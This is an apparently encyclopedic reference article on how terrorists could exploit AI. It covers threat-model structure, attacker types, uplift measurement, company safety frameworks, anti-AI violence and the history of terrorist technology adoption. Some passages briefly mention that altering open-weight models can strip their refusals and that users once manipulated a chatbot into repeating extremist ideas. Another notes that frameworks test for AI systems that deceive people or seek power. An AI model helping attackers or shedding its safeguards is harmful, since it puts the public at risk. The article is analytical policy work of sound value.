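# Terrorists using AI: which technologies they could exploit, and how plausible the scenarios are

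## What a threat model of a terrorist using AI contains

Terrorists already use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to produce and translate propaganda, and a smaller number have asked chatbots for help with attacks. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, examined twelve violent plots in which chatbots had helped the plotters. Analysts disagree about how much difference such help makes. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, finds that AI makes terrorists more efficient but finds little evidence that it changes what they can do. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, assumes that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help has yet to happen, and examines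 how one might.

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack, their aims and means, the weak points they could exploit, and the defences they would face. Computer security specialists have long built such models, and AI companies now build them to judge how people might misuse their products.

### Terrorism and the parts of the model

Governments and scholars have never agreed on one definition of terrorism. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) follows the scholar Alex Schmid in defining it as unlawful violence, or the threat of it, outside regular warfare and typically against civilians, that pursues political, ideological, religious or other objectives and aims to frighten an audience wider than its immediate victims. This section uses that definition, though some cases are hard to classify. The Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram fights soldiers as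 well as terrorising villagers, so some of its uses of AI belong to insurgency. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, and most studies of chatbots and terrorism discuss him, although a British court convicted him of treason, not terrorism. Any count of "AI-enabled terrorist plots" depends on whether it includes cases like these.

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how to model the threat of cyberattacks. The analyst first lays out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. The Forum also wants each scenario to name the attacker, the weaknesses, the techniques, the stages and the likely impact. For terrorism, the same material falls into six parts.

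- **Actor:** who attacks, alone or with others.
- **Intent:** what the attacker wants, and what they would refuse to do.
- **Capability:** what the attacker can do with the skill, money, equipment and time at hand, including any AI.
- **Attack surface:** all the points at which an attacker could exploit or damage a system. It grows as cities and homes fill with networked devices.
- **Barriers:** whatever stands between the plan and the harm, such as police, scarce materials, an AI model's refusals, or the attacker's own nerves.
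- **Consequence:** deaths and damage, but also fear, retaliation and political overreaction, which terrorists often want more than the damage itself.

Discussions of AI tend to go straight from what the technology can do to the harm it could cause, skipping steps such as whether a group intends that harm. Intent alone rules out many scenarios. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that most terrorist groups have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, partly because even very violent groups have supporters they do not want to kill. Cults and individuals who hate society at large lack that restraint.

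Barriers matter just as much, because help with one step changes little if a different step was holding the attacker back. AI developers test for this with what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, in which experts name the obstacle that stops most would-be attackers and testers then check whether a model removes it. Some obstacles have nothing to do with information. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics. On consequences, Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but likelier ones only moderately so. Formal risk estimates assign numbers to some of these parts and multiply them.

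### Three kinds of attacker

A lone attacker plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group. Such an attack can cost very little. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the cost of the 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms at no more than $75. Lone attackers are limited to the skills they have or can learn, but they have no accomplice who might talk and few messages for police to intercept. Asking another person for help would put that secrecy at risk, and a chatbot could offer an alternative. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI combines the adaptability of a human guide with the security of working alone. However, the Combating Terrorism Center points out that using a commercial service can itself give investigators a warning or a trail of evidence.

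A small cell has between two and about a dozen members, usually under informal leadership. They can divide the work and pool their savings, but each extra member, purchase and conversation gives the police another chance to find them. Cells also need little money. Zhang cites a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 money. FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating terrorist financing, reports that self-financed cells are playing a larger role and that the threat from lone individuals, often young ones, is rising.

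Some organised groups hold territory, as Boko Haram does and the Islamic State did when it governed cities in Iraq and Syria. Such a group can raise money from the people and businesses under its control, train specialists, and try again after a failure. Ordinary police cannot reach it in its own territory, but armies, aircraft and foreign intelligence services can. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), Boko Haram has made AI part of both its combat and its daily operations.

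Most terrorist attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 involved lone actors or small, self-initiated cells using fairly simple methods, according to *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the annual terrorism survey by Europol, the EU police agency. The survey counts 45 attacks in ten member states that year.

Planning time is harder to assign to a particular type. Zhang cites American records from 1980 to 2016, in which 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates. About 5% of those took less than a day to plan. A quarter took up to 20 days, and the slowest quarter took more than 285 days.

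Real attackers can also combine features of several types. The September 11 hijackers worked in small teams, but al-Qaeda, which had a sanctuary in Afghanistan, directed them and spent roughly $900,000 in today's money. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, governed no territory but spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A single scale from "weak" to "strong" would misplace one of Zhang's hypothetical profiles, a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone with almost no money, but has scientific training, months of patience and a place in a university laboratory.

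### Six technology layers

AI could help an attacker exploit many technologies, which this reference sorts into six layers. Published taxonomies divide them differently.

- **Advice and planning:** AI could gather scattered public information, fit it to one person's situation and answer follow-up questions.
- **Persuasion and money:** AI could translate and tailor propaganda, keep up conversations with recruits and make fraud more convincing.
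- **Software and networks:** AI could help people with little training find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
- **Drones and vehicles:** AI could take over some of the steering and recognition that now need a skilled operator.
- **Biology and chemistry:** AI could explain specialised literature and help a user work out why a laboratory procedure failed.
- **AI systems themselves:** AI could help an attacker corrupt or redirect the AI systems that other people rely on, much as far-right users once manipulated a Microsoft chatbot into repeating white supremacist ideas.

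The barriers differ greatly between layers. Anyone with a phone can translate a leaflet, but laboratory work requires materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from written instructions. Evidence that AI helps in one layer is therefore weak evidence that it helps in another.

### Adviser, tool or agent

AI can play three roles in an attack. As an adviser, it answers questions and a human does everything else. As a tool, it performs one task on command, such as translating a speech, generating an image or keeping a drone on course. As an agent, it takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with other software, with little human direction. *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which produces content, from agentic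 AI, which plans and acts.

The roles differ in how much work they leave to the human. A person who takes advice still has to buy, build, travel and attack, and can lose heart or get caught at any point. An agent that completes a chain of steps on computers removes some of those points, but a person still has to do physical tasks such as picking up a parcel.

Writers who describe an "autonomous attacker" usually mean an AI system that carries out an attack after a person chooses the aim and starts the system. Cook and colleagues separately discuss AI as an "independent entity" that might harm people without human control. They remark that such a system would not necessarily have an ideology, so any harm it caused would not count as terrorism under the definition above.

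No publicly documented terrorist attack appears to have been carried out by an AI agent acting on human intent. The plots that ICCT analysed involved chatbots used as advisers. RSIS treats agents that recruit extremists as a future possibility, and adds that a 2017 finding that terrorists had never caused physical destruction by cyber means still largely holds. *Next-Generation Terrorism* (d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) offers case studies of malign use of agentic AI, but it counts simple "reflex" systems as agents, and even so it describes the current rate of use as low. An attack carried out by an agent could have gone unnoticed, or be recorded only in unpublished government files.

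### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what they could do with a search engine, books and other people. A harmless example shows why the second half of that definition matters. Suppose thirty novices each try to repair a small engine in an afternoon. Ten have only the printed manual, ten have the manual and a search engine, and ten have both of those and a chatbot. Three succeed with the manual alone, six with the search engine added, and seven with the chatbot added as well. The chatbot's uplift over ordinary internet access is one repair in ten. A researcher who compared the chatbot users only with the manual readers would report four in ten, and would credit the chatbot with what the search engine did. (With groups this small, the one extra repair might also be luck.)

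The counterfactual is what would have happened if the person had not used AI. Nobody can observe this for a single individual, so researchers use a comparison group, which criminal cases lack. For example, CSIS cites an Indian charge sheet alleging that the main accused in a 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about explosive devices from both YouTube and ChatGPT. Even if the allegation is true, the charge sheet doesn't establish whether the bombing could have happened without ChatGPT.

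Uplift also depends on who receives it. A trained mechanic would gain little from the chatbot because they already know most of what it could explain. A novice might get a perfect explanation and still shear off a rusted bolt because they lack tacit knowledge. A confident wrong answer could leave the novice worse off than if they had used the manual.

"Uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that RAND, the American research institute, counts any rise in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses "uplift studies" only for studies of the help bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. Two reports of "significant uplift"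 may therefore describe different things.

### Frontier models, open-weight models and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are closed, meaning the developer keeps the files on its own servers and sells access. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, or that detect and block misuse. Developers combine several because no single one has proved sufficient. The developer of a closed model can also monitor for suspicious use, tighten its filters and shut accounts. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Open-weight models benefit researchers and small firms, but the developer can't monitor or recall them once the files are released, and altering a model may remove its built-in refusals. In May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models, of every quality, on the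 sharing site Hugging Face. The gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier is shrinking, and Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that puts it at six months to a year. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore do more to delay a determined attacker than to stop one.

### The kinds of evidence

There are nine main kinds of evidence about terrorists and AI, and much of the disagreement in the field arises because people use one kind to answer a question that calls for another. Trials have a comparison group, which records of real plots lack, but they study volunteers who don't intend harm and have no reason to fear the police, rather than real terrorists.

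| Kind of evidence | Question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Which attackers and harms do analysts and companies have in mind? | How likely each one is |
| History | How have terrorists taken up earlier technologies? | Whether AI will follow the same pattern |
| Online monitoring | What do extremists publish and discuss about AI? | Private use, and whether propaganda persuades anyone |
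| Case reports | What did known plotters ask of a chatbot? | What they would have done without it, and plots nobody found |
| Interviews | How does a group use AI from the inside? | Whether the accounts are accurate or typical |
| Attack records | How often do attackers use a technology, and with what harm? | Often, whether AI played any part |
| Tests of models | Will a model help, and is its help correct? | Whether a person could act on it |
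| Trials with people | How much better do people perform with AI than without it? | How real attackers would fare outside the trial |
| Risk estimates | How large is the danger overall? | Whether the assumptions behind the figures hold |

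## How analysts and AI companies sort the risks

A classification of risks influences which attacks people prepare for, though it doesn't show how likely those attacks are. AI companies test their models for the dangers they have listed, and regulators use their own lists to question the companies. Analysts have classified terrorist misuse of AI in three main ways: by the domain in which the harm occurs, by the stage of an attack at which AI helps, and by how severe the harm could be.

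The choice of scheme affects whether ordinary cases are covered. Suppose a man who belongs to no group asks a chatbot to help him plan a knife attack on strangers, with no biological, chemical or cyber element. Lone actors and small cells using simple methods accounted for most of the attacks and plots in Europol's survey for 2025, so a scheme that leaves out cases like his would miss much of the terrorism that Europe faces.

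### Domains: digital, physical and political

Much later work borrows its structure from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which 26 authors from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions published in 2018. They considered states, criminals and terrorists together and sorted the threats into those to digital security (such as AI-assisted hacking), physical security (such as drone attacks) and political security (such as surveillance and disinformation). They expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and make the typical attack more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. They acknowledged that the categories overlap, since someone who hacks a networked machine could injure people near it.

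Three years later, the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI) and Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT) applied the scheme to terrorism in a joint report. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021) finds "political" an awkward category because most people already understand terrorism to have a political motive. It keeps cyberattacks and physical attacks as the two main types and adds financing, propaganda and disinformation, and a mixed group of "other operational tactics" such as surveillance, fake online identities and doctored passports.

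The man with the knife would count as a physical threat in both schemes, but readers can learn little from that label about how AI helped him. The UN report's examples of AI-enabled physical attacks are driverless vehicles, drones that recognise faces, and biological weapons aimed at people with particular genes. None of its headings covers a person who asks an AI system for advice. The omission is understandable because the report came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it shows that a list of technologies drawn up in advance can miss later ones.

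The report also includes a small survey from a meeting in February 2021, where UNICRI and UNCCT asked 27 people from governments, industry, universities and international organisations how likely the malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes was. Twelve (44%) answered "very likely", fifteen (56%) "somewhat likely", and nobody "unlikely". In the discussion afterwards, participants pointed to the growing accessibility of AI, the ease of scaling up attacks, the ability of even a failed attack to spread fear, and society's dependence on data and technology.

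This is weak evidence about the size of the threat. The organisers had convened the experts to review and validate a report on terrorist misuse of AI, so people who thought the subject unimportant were unlikely to be among them. The question, as published, also has no date and no minimum level of harm, so every respondent would be right even if a terrorist only used AI to translate one leaflet in 2040. The report found no clear evidence that terrorist organisations had used AI at all. It also cited the UN team that monitors the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, which had seen neither group make significant progress in its abuse of technology in late 2020.

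Some security scholars go further and argue that UN guidance of this kind helps to construct the threat it describes. They point out that the guidance concedes the lack of evidence, then suggests that the better question is "when" terrorists will adopt AI, rather than whether. Experts also scored fictional scenarios between 2.8 and 3.8 out of 5 for likelihood, which the scholars say makes speculation look like measurement. In their view, readers may take the figures as neutral science because they come from specialised UN bodies, and governments can then use them to justify exceptional measures, including AI-based counterterrorism, against something that has not happened.

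The criticism of the survey and the scores is persuasive, but it is less persuasive as a reason to set the subject aside, because investigators have since found that people used chatbots in real plots. Those plots do not confirm the 2021 forecast in detail, since the report had no separate heading for asking a chatbot for advice.

### Stages of an attack

In work published by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, d'Amato and colleagues divide the problem by stage. They borrow a model of "malevolent innovation", the process by which people develop new ways to do harm, and ask whether an attacker uses an AI tool to generate ideas, plan the attack or execute it.

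In this scheme, the man with the knife is generating ideas if he asks the chatbot what sort of attack to carry out, and planning if he asks how to prepare for it. The chatbot takes no part in the execution. Sorting by stage also shows who could still stop him. The chatbot's developer might notice the conversation during the first two stages, but once he sets out, only the police or bystanders can prevent the attack, unless he changes his mind.

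The scheme is also useful for AI agents, because they differ in which stages they can take over. The NCITE team distinguishes reflex agents, which respond to a signal in a fixed way, from goal-based agents, which choose steps towards an aim, and learning agents, which improve with experience. A reflex agent that keeps a drone steady could help execute an attack without having any role in planning it. A goal-based agent could, in principle, help at all three stages.

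However, sorting by stage does not distinguish risks by severity, since a question about a knife and a question about a pathogen both count as planning. The scheme also suits attacks better than organisations, because propaganda and translation can sustain a movement for years without being part of any particular attack. CSIS expects much of AI's effect to come from lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and disinformation, as well as to planning. One taxonomy divides misuse far more finely, into 152 types, but a longer list does not settle which types deserve the most attention.

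### Severity

The leading AI companies give most attention to the types that could do the most damage. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often and the details differ, but the method is similar. A company names a few areas in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, sets a capability threshold for each, and tests new models against the thresholds. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, judges whether its new models have crossed its thresholds for biological weapons.

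According to *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026), the companies concentrate on CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives, cyberattacks, and AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A knife attacker might kill several people but would not reach any of these thresholds, because the frameworks deal with catastrophes. Heath quotes a definition from the Center for AI Safety that associates catastrophes with "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people".

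Bombers are harder to classify. Some lists extend CBRN to "CBRNE", adding explosives, so an attacker might come under a framework by switching to a bomb, even if his motive stays the same. Thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on the user's motive.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid the use of their products for terrorism, and a model's ordinary safeguards should lead it to refuse to help someone planning a knife attack. But such refusals fall under everyday content policy, which carries less formal weight than a threshold that can hold up a model's release.

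### Heath's argument that terrorism falls through the gap

Heath, who runs an AI safety company, argues that this division of labour leaves no one responsible for addressing terrorism. He finds that none of the three frameworks treats terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk area. OpenAI's comes closest, because it names terrorists among the people who might seek CBRN weapons.

He also looked at system cards, the documents in which companies report how they tested a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of forbidden content, and Anthropic used extremism as a scenario in testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash contains nothing similar. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so an outsider cannot tell whether the man with the knife, who may never mention a cause, would count as an extremist.

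Heath finds a similar gap among public bodies. The table shows how he read their documents and proposals in August 2026.

| Body or document | What it covers | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | CBRN weapons and explosives, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The EU's AI Office can demand access to models and impose large fines |
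| UK AI Security Institute | Criminal misuse, with no separate mention of terrorism | No real enforcement power |
| Risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency | AI risks in general, with no mention of terrorism | No real enforcement power |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a US bill | Terrorist use of generative AI | None: officials would report to Congress |
| UN Office of Counter-Terrorism guide | Extremist misuse of AI, with a template for assessing the risk | None: the guide is voluntary |

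On this reading, the EU Code matters most to his argument because the EU is the only body with real power over developers, and its Code does not single out terrorism. The bodies that do have no such power. The Code's four named risks would still cover many terrorists. Someone who wanted a chemical weapon or planned to hack a power station would fall under the first two, and AI-written recruitment material might count as harmful manipulation, but the man with the knife fits none of the four.

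The American bill was still a proposal when Heath wrote. It would require intelligence and homeland security officials to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year for six years, but would not require developers to test or change anything. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, an article for War on the Rocks, Hersman (2026) describes a broader White House measure, the National Security Presidential Memorandum of 5 June 2026. She says it calls for national security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, secure AI systems and defend against AI-enabled threats. Hersman thinks the time for general principles has passed, and proposes an "AI threat fusion center" to bring together what intelligence agencies, companies and independent researchers know.

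The United States and EU members can also restrict exports of technology that might help terrorists. Heath knew of no public case of a government using that power on an AI model, although Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came under temporary export controls in June 2026.

Other writers share his concern about priorities. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, warns that the US government and AI industry could focus on the most dangerous threats and overlook the most probable ones. Juelich, who studies Boko Haram, wants governments and companies to concentrate on what she calls the "operational middle ground", which the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* describes as the routine problems that AI already helps extremist groups solve. Czerwinsky and Macdonald's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*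 (2026) similarly calls for safety measures and regulation that better match how people use these tools in practice.

The gap also affects the tools that companies share. Many companies belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which keeps a database of digital fingerprints, or "hashes", of known terrorist material. Platforms can check new uploads against the database and remove matches. This works for reposted propaganda videos, but AI can keep producing new variants, and a private conversation with a chatbot may leave nothing to match. Heath wants the system to also cover signs of model misuse. He also proposes regular adversarial testing on terrorism, and permanent staff and funding for the subject in government AI institutes.

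His review shows that a category is missing, but not that people are less safe as a result. The industry has given the subject some attention. GIFCT (2025) examined 13 AI governance frameworks for a policy brief on extremist exploitation of generative AI. Heath also overstates one part of the gap. He writes that no AI benchmark focused specifically on terrorism and violent extremism until July 2026, but later describes an academic one from 2025. He also has a professional stake in the issue, because his company turns adversarial test results into governance advice and he does such testing himself for OpenAI and Anthropic.

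### The case for severity thresholds

Companies have good reasons to draw the line where they do. A rare attack can matter more than many common ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that help from a chatbot leads to five extra knife attacks a year, each killing two people, for a total of ten deaths. Suppose the same model also creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an engineered outbreak that kills 100,000 people. Over time, the outbreak risk averages 100 deaths a year, ten times as many as the knife attacks, even though most decades would pass without an outbreak.

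The comparison depends on the probability. If the chance of the outbreak is one in a million, its average toll falls to one death every ten years, and the knife attacks kill a hundred times as many people on average. Severity thresholds therefore make sense only if the chance of catastrophe is more than negligible. According to the Belfer Center, AI developers and the government institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists as a credible concern. That is a reason to test for it, though "credible" covers a wide range of probabilities.

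Uplift is also likely to be greater for complex weapons. A knife attack takes little knowledge, but lack of expertise is a much larger obstacle to making a biological weapon, and good advice could remove it. Experiments are needed to test whether it does so in practice.

Testers also cannot measure "terrorism" the way they can check whether a model answers virology questions correctly. The word refers partly to the attacker's purpose, and a novelist, a student and an attacker might all type the same question. A threshold based on capability avoids this difficulty, and the safeguards it triggers work against a blackmailer or a hostile state as well as a terrorist.

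Heath acknowledges that some terrorism scholars consider the danger overstated and terrorists' use of AI largely ad hoc and experimental. Broekaret and Clarke criticise the assumption that any new destructive tactic must transform terrorism or radicalise large numbers of people. Their caution applies both to the catastrophes the companies test for and to everyday misuse. They also give an example that supports Heath. Extremists spent years building recruitment pipelines on social media and chat applications before those platforms had content moderation teams, and none of that activity would have reached a catastrophic threshold.

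These arguments justify stricter rules for catastrophic capabilities, but not leaving other risks unmeasured. A company could keep its strongest safeguards for biology and cyberattacks while also defining what counts as help with conventional violence and publishing how often its models provide it. Without such figures, outsiders have to trust that ordinary safeguards would keep a model from helping someone plan a knife attack.

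### AI as tool, target and grievance

The schemes above mainly concern terrorists who use AI as a tool. AI can also be the target of an attack or the grievance behind it. An arsonist who burns a data centre is attacking AI's infrastructure and may never have used AI. An attacker could also tamper with an AI system itself, which takes different skills. Someone who shoots at a politician's home because the politician supported a data centre is acting on a grievance about AI, even though the attack neither uses nor targets an AI system.

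One person could combine all three by asking a chatbot for help with an attack on an AI company that they blame for ruining their life. Only the request for help is relevant to uplift, so an analyst who counted every "AI-related attack" together would exaggerate how much AI helps attackers.

Analysts have recently begun to study grievances about AI as a separate subject. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for CSIS, McCabe (2026) asks whether fears about AI will motivate terrorist attacks. McCabe compares the record of anti-AI violence so far with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. Testing a model would not answer this question, because a person could hate an AI company even if its chatbot refused every dangerous request.

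Recorded attacks have targeted both property and people. According to GIFCT's academic arm, GNET (2026), a group called Vulkangruppe sabotaged Tesla in 2024 and burned power cables in Berlin in 2026, leaving thousands of people without electricity. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a Texas man over an alleged attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Four days before the alleged attack, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that counterterrorism specialists have focused on AI as a tool and given too little attention to cases like these.

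Anti-technology violence is much older than chatbots. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a movement that goes back decades but has become more visible in a recent series of attacks in Europe and North America, including an anarchist cell's arson at a construction site in November 2025. GNET also finds that the new incidents resemble earlier ones. AI may therefore be, at least in part, a source of new targets for an existing movement rather than a new cause.

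AI could still widen the movement's appeal. People of any ideology may fear for their jobs, their sense of purpose or humanity's survival. Some analysts add that automated decisions often leave nobody obvious to blame, so a worker who loses a job to software, or a claimant whom an algorithm turns down, may direct their anger at a well-known executive or a nearby data centre. There have been too few cases so far to confirm this theory of how violence could develop.

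The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, analysed anti-AI posts on social media and found that the most common threat was the physical sabotage of data centres. Users complained about the economic and environmental costs of AI, and about companies and governments that seemed indifferent. A small but growing number of comments were violent. Such posts show what makes people angry, but very few people who post a threat carry it out.

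American police and intelligence agencies have begun to use the category "anti-technology extremists". Gizmodo reports that WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centres, some of which appear to connect anti-AI sentiment with possible domestic terrorism. The category could help investigators notice attackers who fit no familiar ideology, but it could also draw lawful protesters into terrorism files. The UN's critics have a similar fear about official descriptions of future threats.

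In interviews with The National (2026), Lubrano and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who study anti-technology violence, warned against equating organised opposition to data centres, or calls for AI regulation, with extremism. Lubrano said that people harmed by progress have every right to help shape it, and that listening to their concerns could reduce extremism. Veilleux-Lepage criticised technology executives who treat regulation as a concession to extremists, and thought that many in the industry had reacted wrongly to New York's temporary halt on new data centres.

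## What the history of terrorist technology suggests

The burning of power cables in Berlin and the shooting at a councillor's home in Indianapolis involved old methods, as most terrorism does. Analysts who doubt that AI will transform terrorism rely heavily on that record. They argue that terrorists adopt a technology only after others have made it cheap and dependable, and keep using simple weapons for as long as those work. Other analysts accept the history but draw the opposite conclusion, because anyone can now download a capable AI model and run it in private.

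### Why terrorists keep to simple weapons

Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of all terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to a CSIS brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian. They attribute this mainly to the consequences of failure. A software company can release a product that flops and try again a month later, but a terrorist group whose new bomb doesn't explode has wasted scarce time and money and embarrassed itself. Mistakes can also expose its members, deprive it of a safe haven or provoke a government into retaliating.

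Testing makes failure less likely, but each experiment gives intelligence services another chance to watch or infiltrate the group. Few groups have first-rate scientists or engineers, and those that do can lose them. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how the Islamic State made its vehicle bombs deadlier through years of trial and error in Iraq and Syria. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the bombs got worse, mainly because so many of the engineers were dying. Much of their knowledge was tacit, so the group lost it when they died.

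Cautious groups can still be inventive. The September 11 hijackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack, in a way nobody had before. The Islamic State at its height used commercial social media better than most governments did. Both groups found new uses for technology that others had developed. CSIS expects terrorists to do the same with AI, relying on commercial and open models rather than building their own, and expects the results to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

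The 80% figure is good evidence of which weapons attackers choose, but weak evidence of how they prepare. A shooting planned with a chatbot's help is still recorded as a shooting, so AI could help plan every gun and bomb attack of the next decade without changing the figure. Counting attacks also gives a bomb that hurts nobody the same weight as a massacre. The September 11 hijackers, for example, killed nearly 3,000 people without guns or bombs, but a count of attacks doesn't reflect that toll.

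### How the Islamic State takes up new tools

Broekaert and Clarke describe four phases in terrorists' adoption of a technology. Early attempts often go badly. Users then refine their tactics while manufacturers improve the product. A breakthrough follows, with a sharp rise in effective use. Finally, governments and companies develop countermeasures, and each side keeps adapting to the other. Clumsy first attempts are therefore weak evidence that a technology will stay harmless.

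Within the Islamic State, fighters and supporters usually try new technologies first, and the group's official media endorse what works. AI has followed this pattern so far. Supporters began making images with generative AI in about 2023, and that August an unofficial outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. In 2024 supporters argued over whether their religion permitted AI-generated newsreaders. Official guidance came only in June 2025, when the magazine of the group's Afghan and Pakistani branch declared the use of AI a personal religious duty. The branch soon retracted that ruling as a mistake but left the rest of the article in place.

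Someone who read only official publications would have missed about two years of experiments. Even in 2025, the magazine's advice showed a shallow grasp of the technology and did not discuss using AI in attacks. Supporters discussed such uses among themselves, but Broekaert and Clarke found more ideas than signs that anyone had carried them out. The group's use of AI for attacks appears to be in the first of Broekaert and Clarke's four phases.

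Ideology also affects which tools a movement will accept. Jihadists generally regard technology as morally neutral, whoever made it. Violent racist movements tend to distrust technology companies and prefer to develop their own tools, so they may be more attracted to AI models they can run themselves.

A slow start can also mislead observers. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was still using old-fashioned web forums when social media was about to take over. Three years later, al-Qaeda and its associates were adopting social media in earnest. Fishman expects a similar delay with AI. He discloses a commercial interest in the subject, as he is co-founder of a company that sells safety tools to AI developers.

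Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated how terrorists would use new technology. Some analysts dismissed early warnings about drones because they pictured terrorists trying to copy large American military aircraft, but the Islamic State adapted small drones. President Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. In the years after his warning, many attackers turned to knives and vehicles.

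### Affordances, and what makes a technology attractive

Some terrorism scholars explain this record with the theory of affordances. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers to an animal or person. A tree can offer food, a lookout or an escape from a predator. What a tool affords likewise depends on who is using it and why, as well as on how it is made. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA began using a Swiss pocket timer in its bombs that the manufacturer had designed to remind drivers when their parking was about to run out.

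The theory allows for two kinds of error. People can overlook a use that a tool has, as everyone but the IRA presumably had with the timer. They can also see a use that isn't there, which theorists call a false affordance. A chatbot's fluent but wrong answer is one example.

Two lists of criteria try to specify what terrorists look for in a technology. One comes from the criminologists Graeme Newman and Ronald Clarke, in a guide for police chiefs published by the COPS Office, the community policing arm of the US Justice Department. The initials of their criteria spell MURDEROUS: multipurpose, undetectable, removable (portable), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. Newman and Clarke consider "obtainable" perhaps the most important.

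Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, has a similar list of ten traits for technologies in general: accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable. Her main historical examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. The technologies she has in mind matter because so many people can get them, though a review from Air University Press notes that they are "no longer cutting-edge" and are often inferior to what governments have.

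Cronin's work on dynamite offers some evidence that availability matters, because attackers seem to have used what was close at hand. She examined 1,291 reported bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to War on the Rocks. However, the factories may also have stood near the cities and industries that the attackers wanted to hit, so distance alone does not prove that availability mattered.

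Nobody has properly tested either list. Newman and Clarke say they arrived at theirs "by trying to think like terrorists" and that research could refine it. Neither list weights its criteria, so two analysts could score the same technology differently without either making a mistake.

### How chatbots score

The scholars who apply affordance theory to AI group the nineteen criteria under three headings: capability (what the technology can do), availability (how easily a terrorist can use it) and effect (its physical and psychological impact). The table applies these headings to an ordinary commercial chatbot and to an open-weight model run privately without safeguards.

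| Heading | Main criteria | Commercial chatbot | Private open-weight model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Multipurpose, reliable, mature, portable, concealable, customisable | Handles many tasks but makes errors, and safeguards restrict it | Handles many tasks, usually less well, and the user can alter it |
| Availability | Obtainable, cheap, simple, undetectable, safe | Free or cheap and very easy to use, but the company may notice misuse | Free to download but harder to set up, and no company is watching |
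| Effect | Destructive, enjoyable, effective | Depends on what the user does with the answers | Depends on what the user does with the answers |

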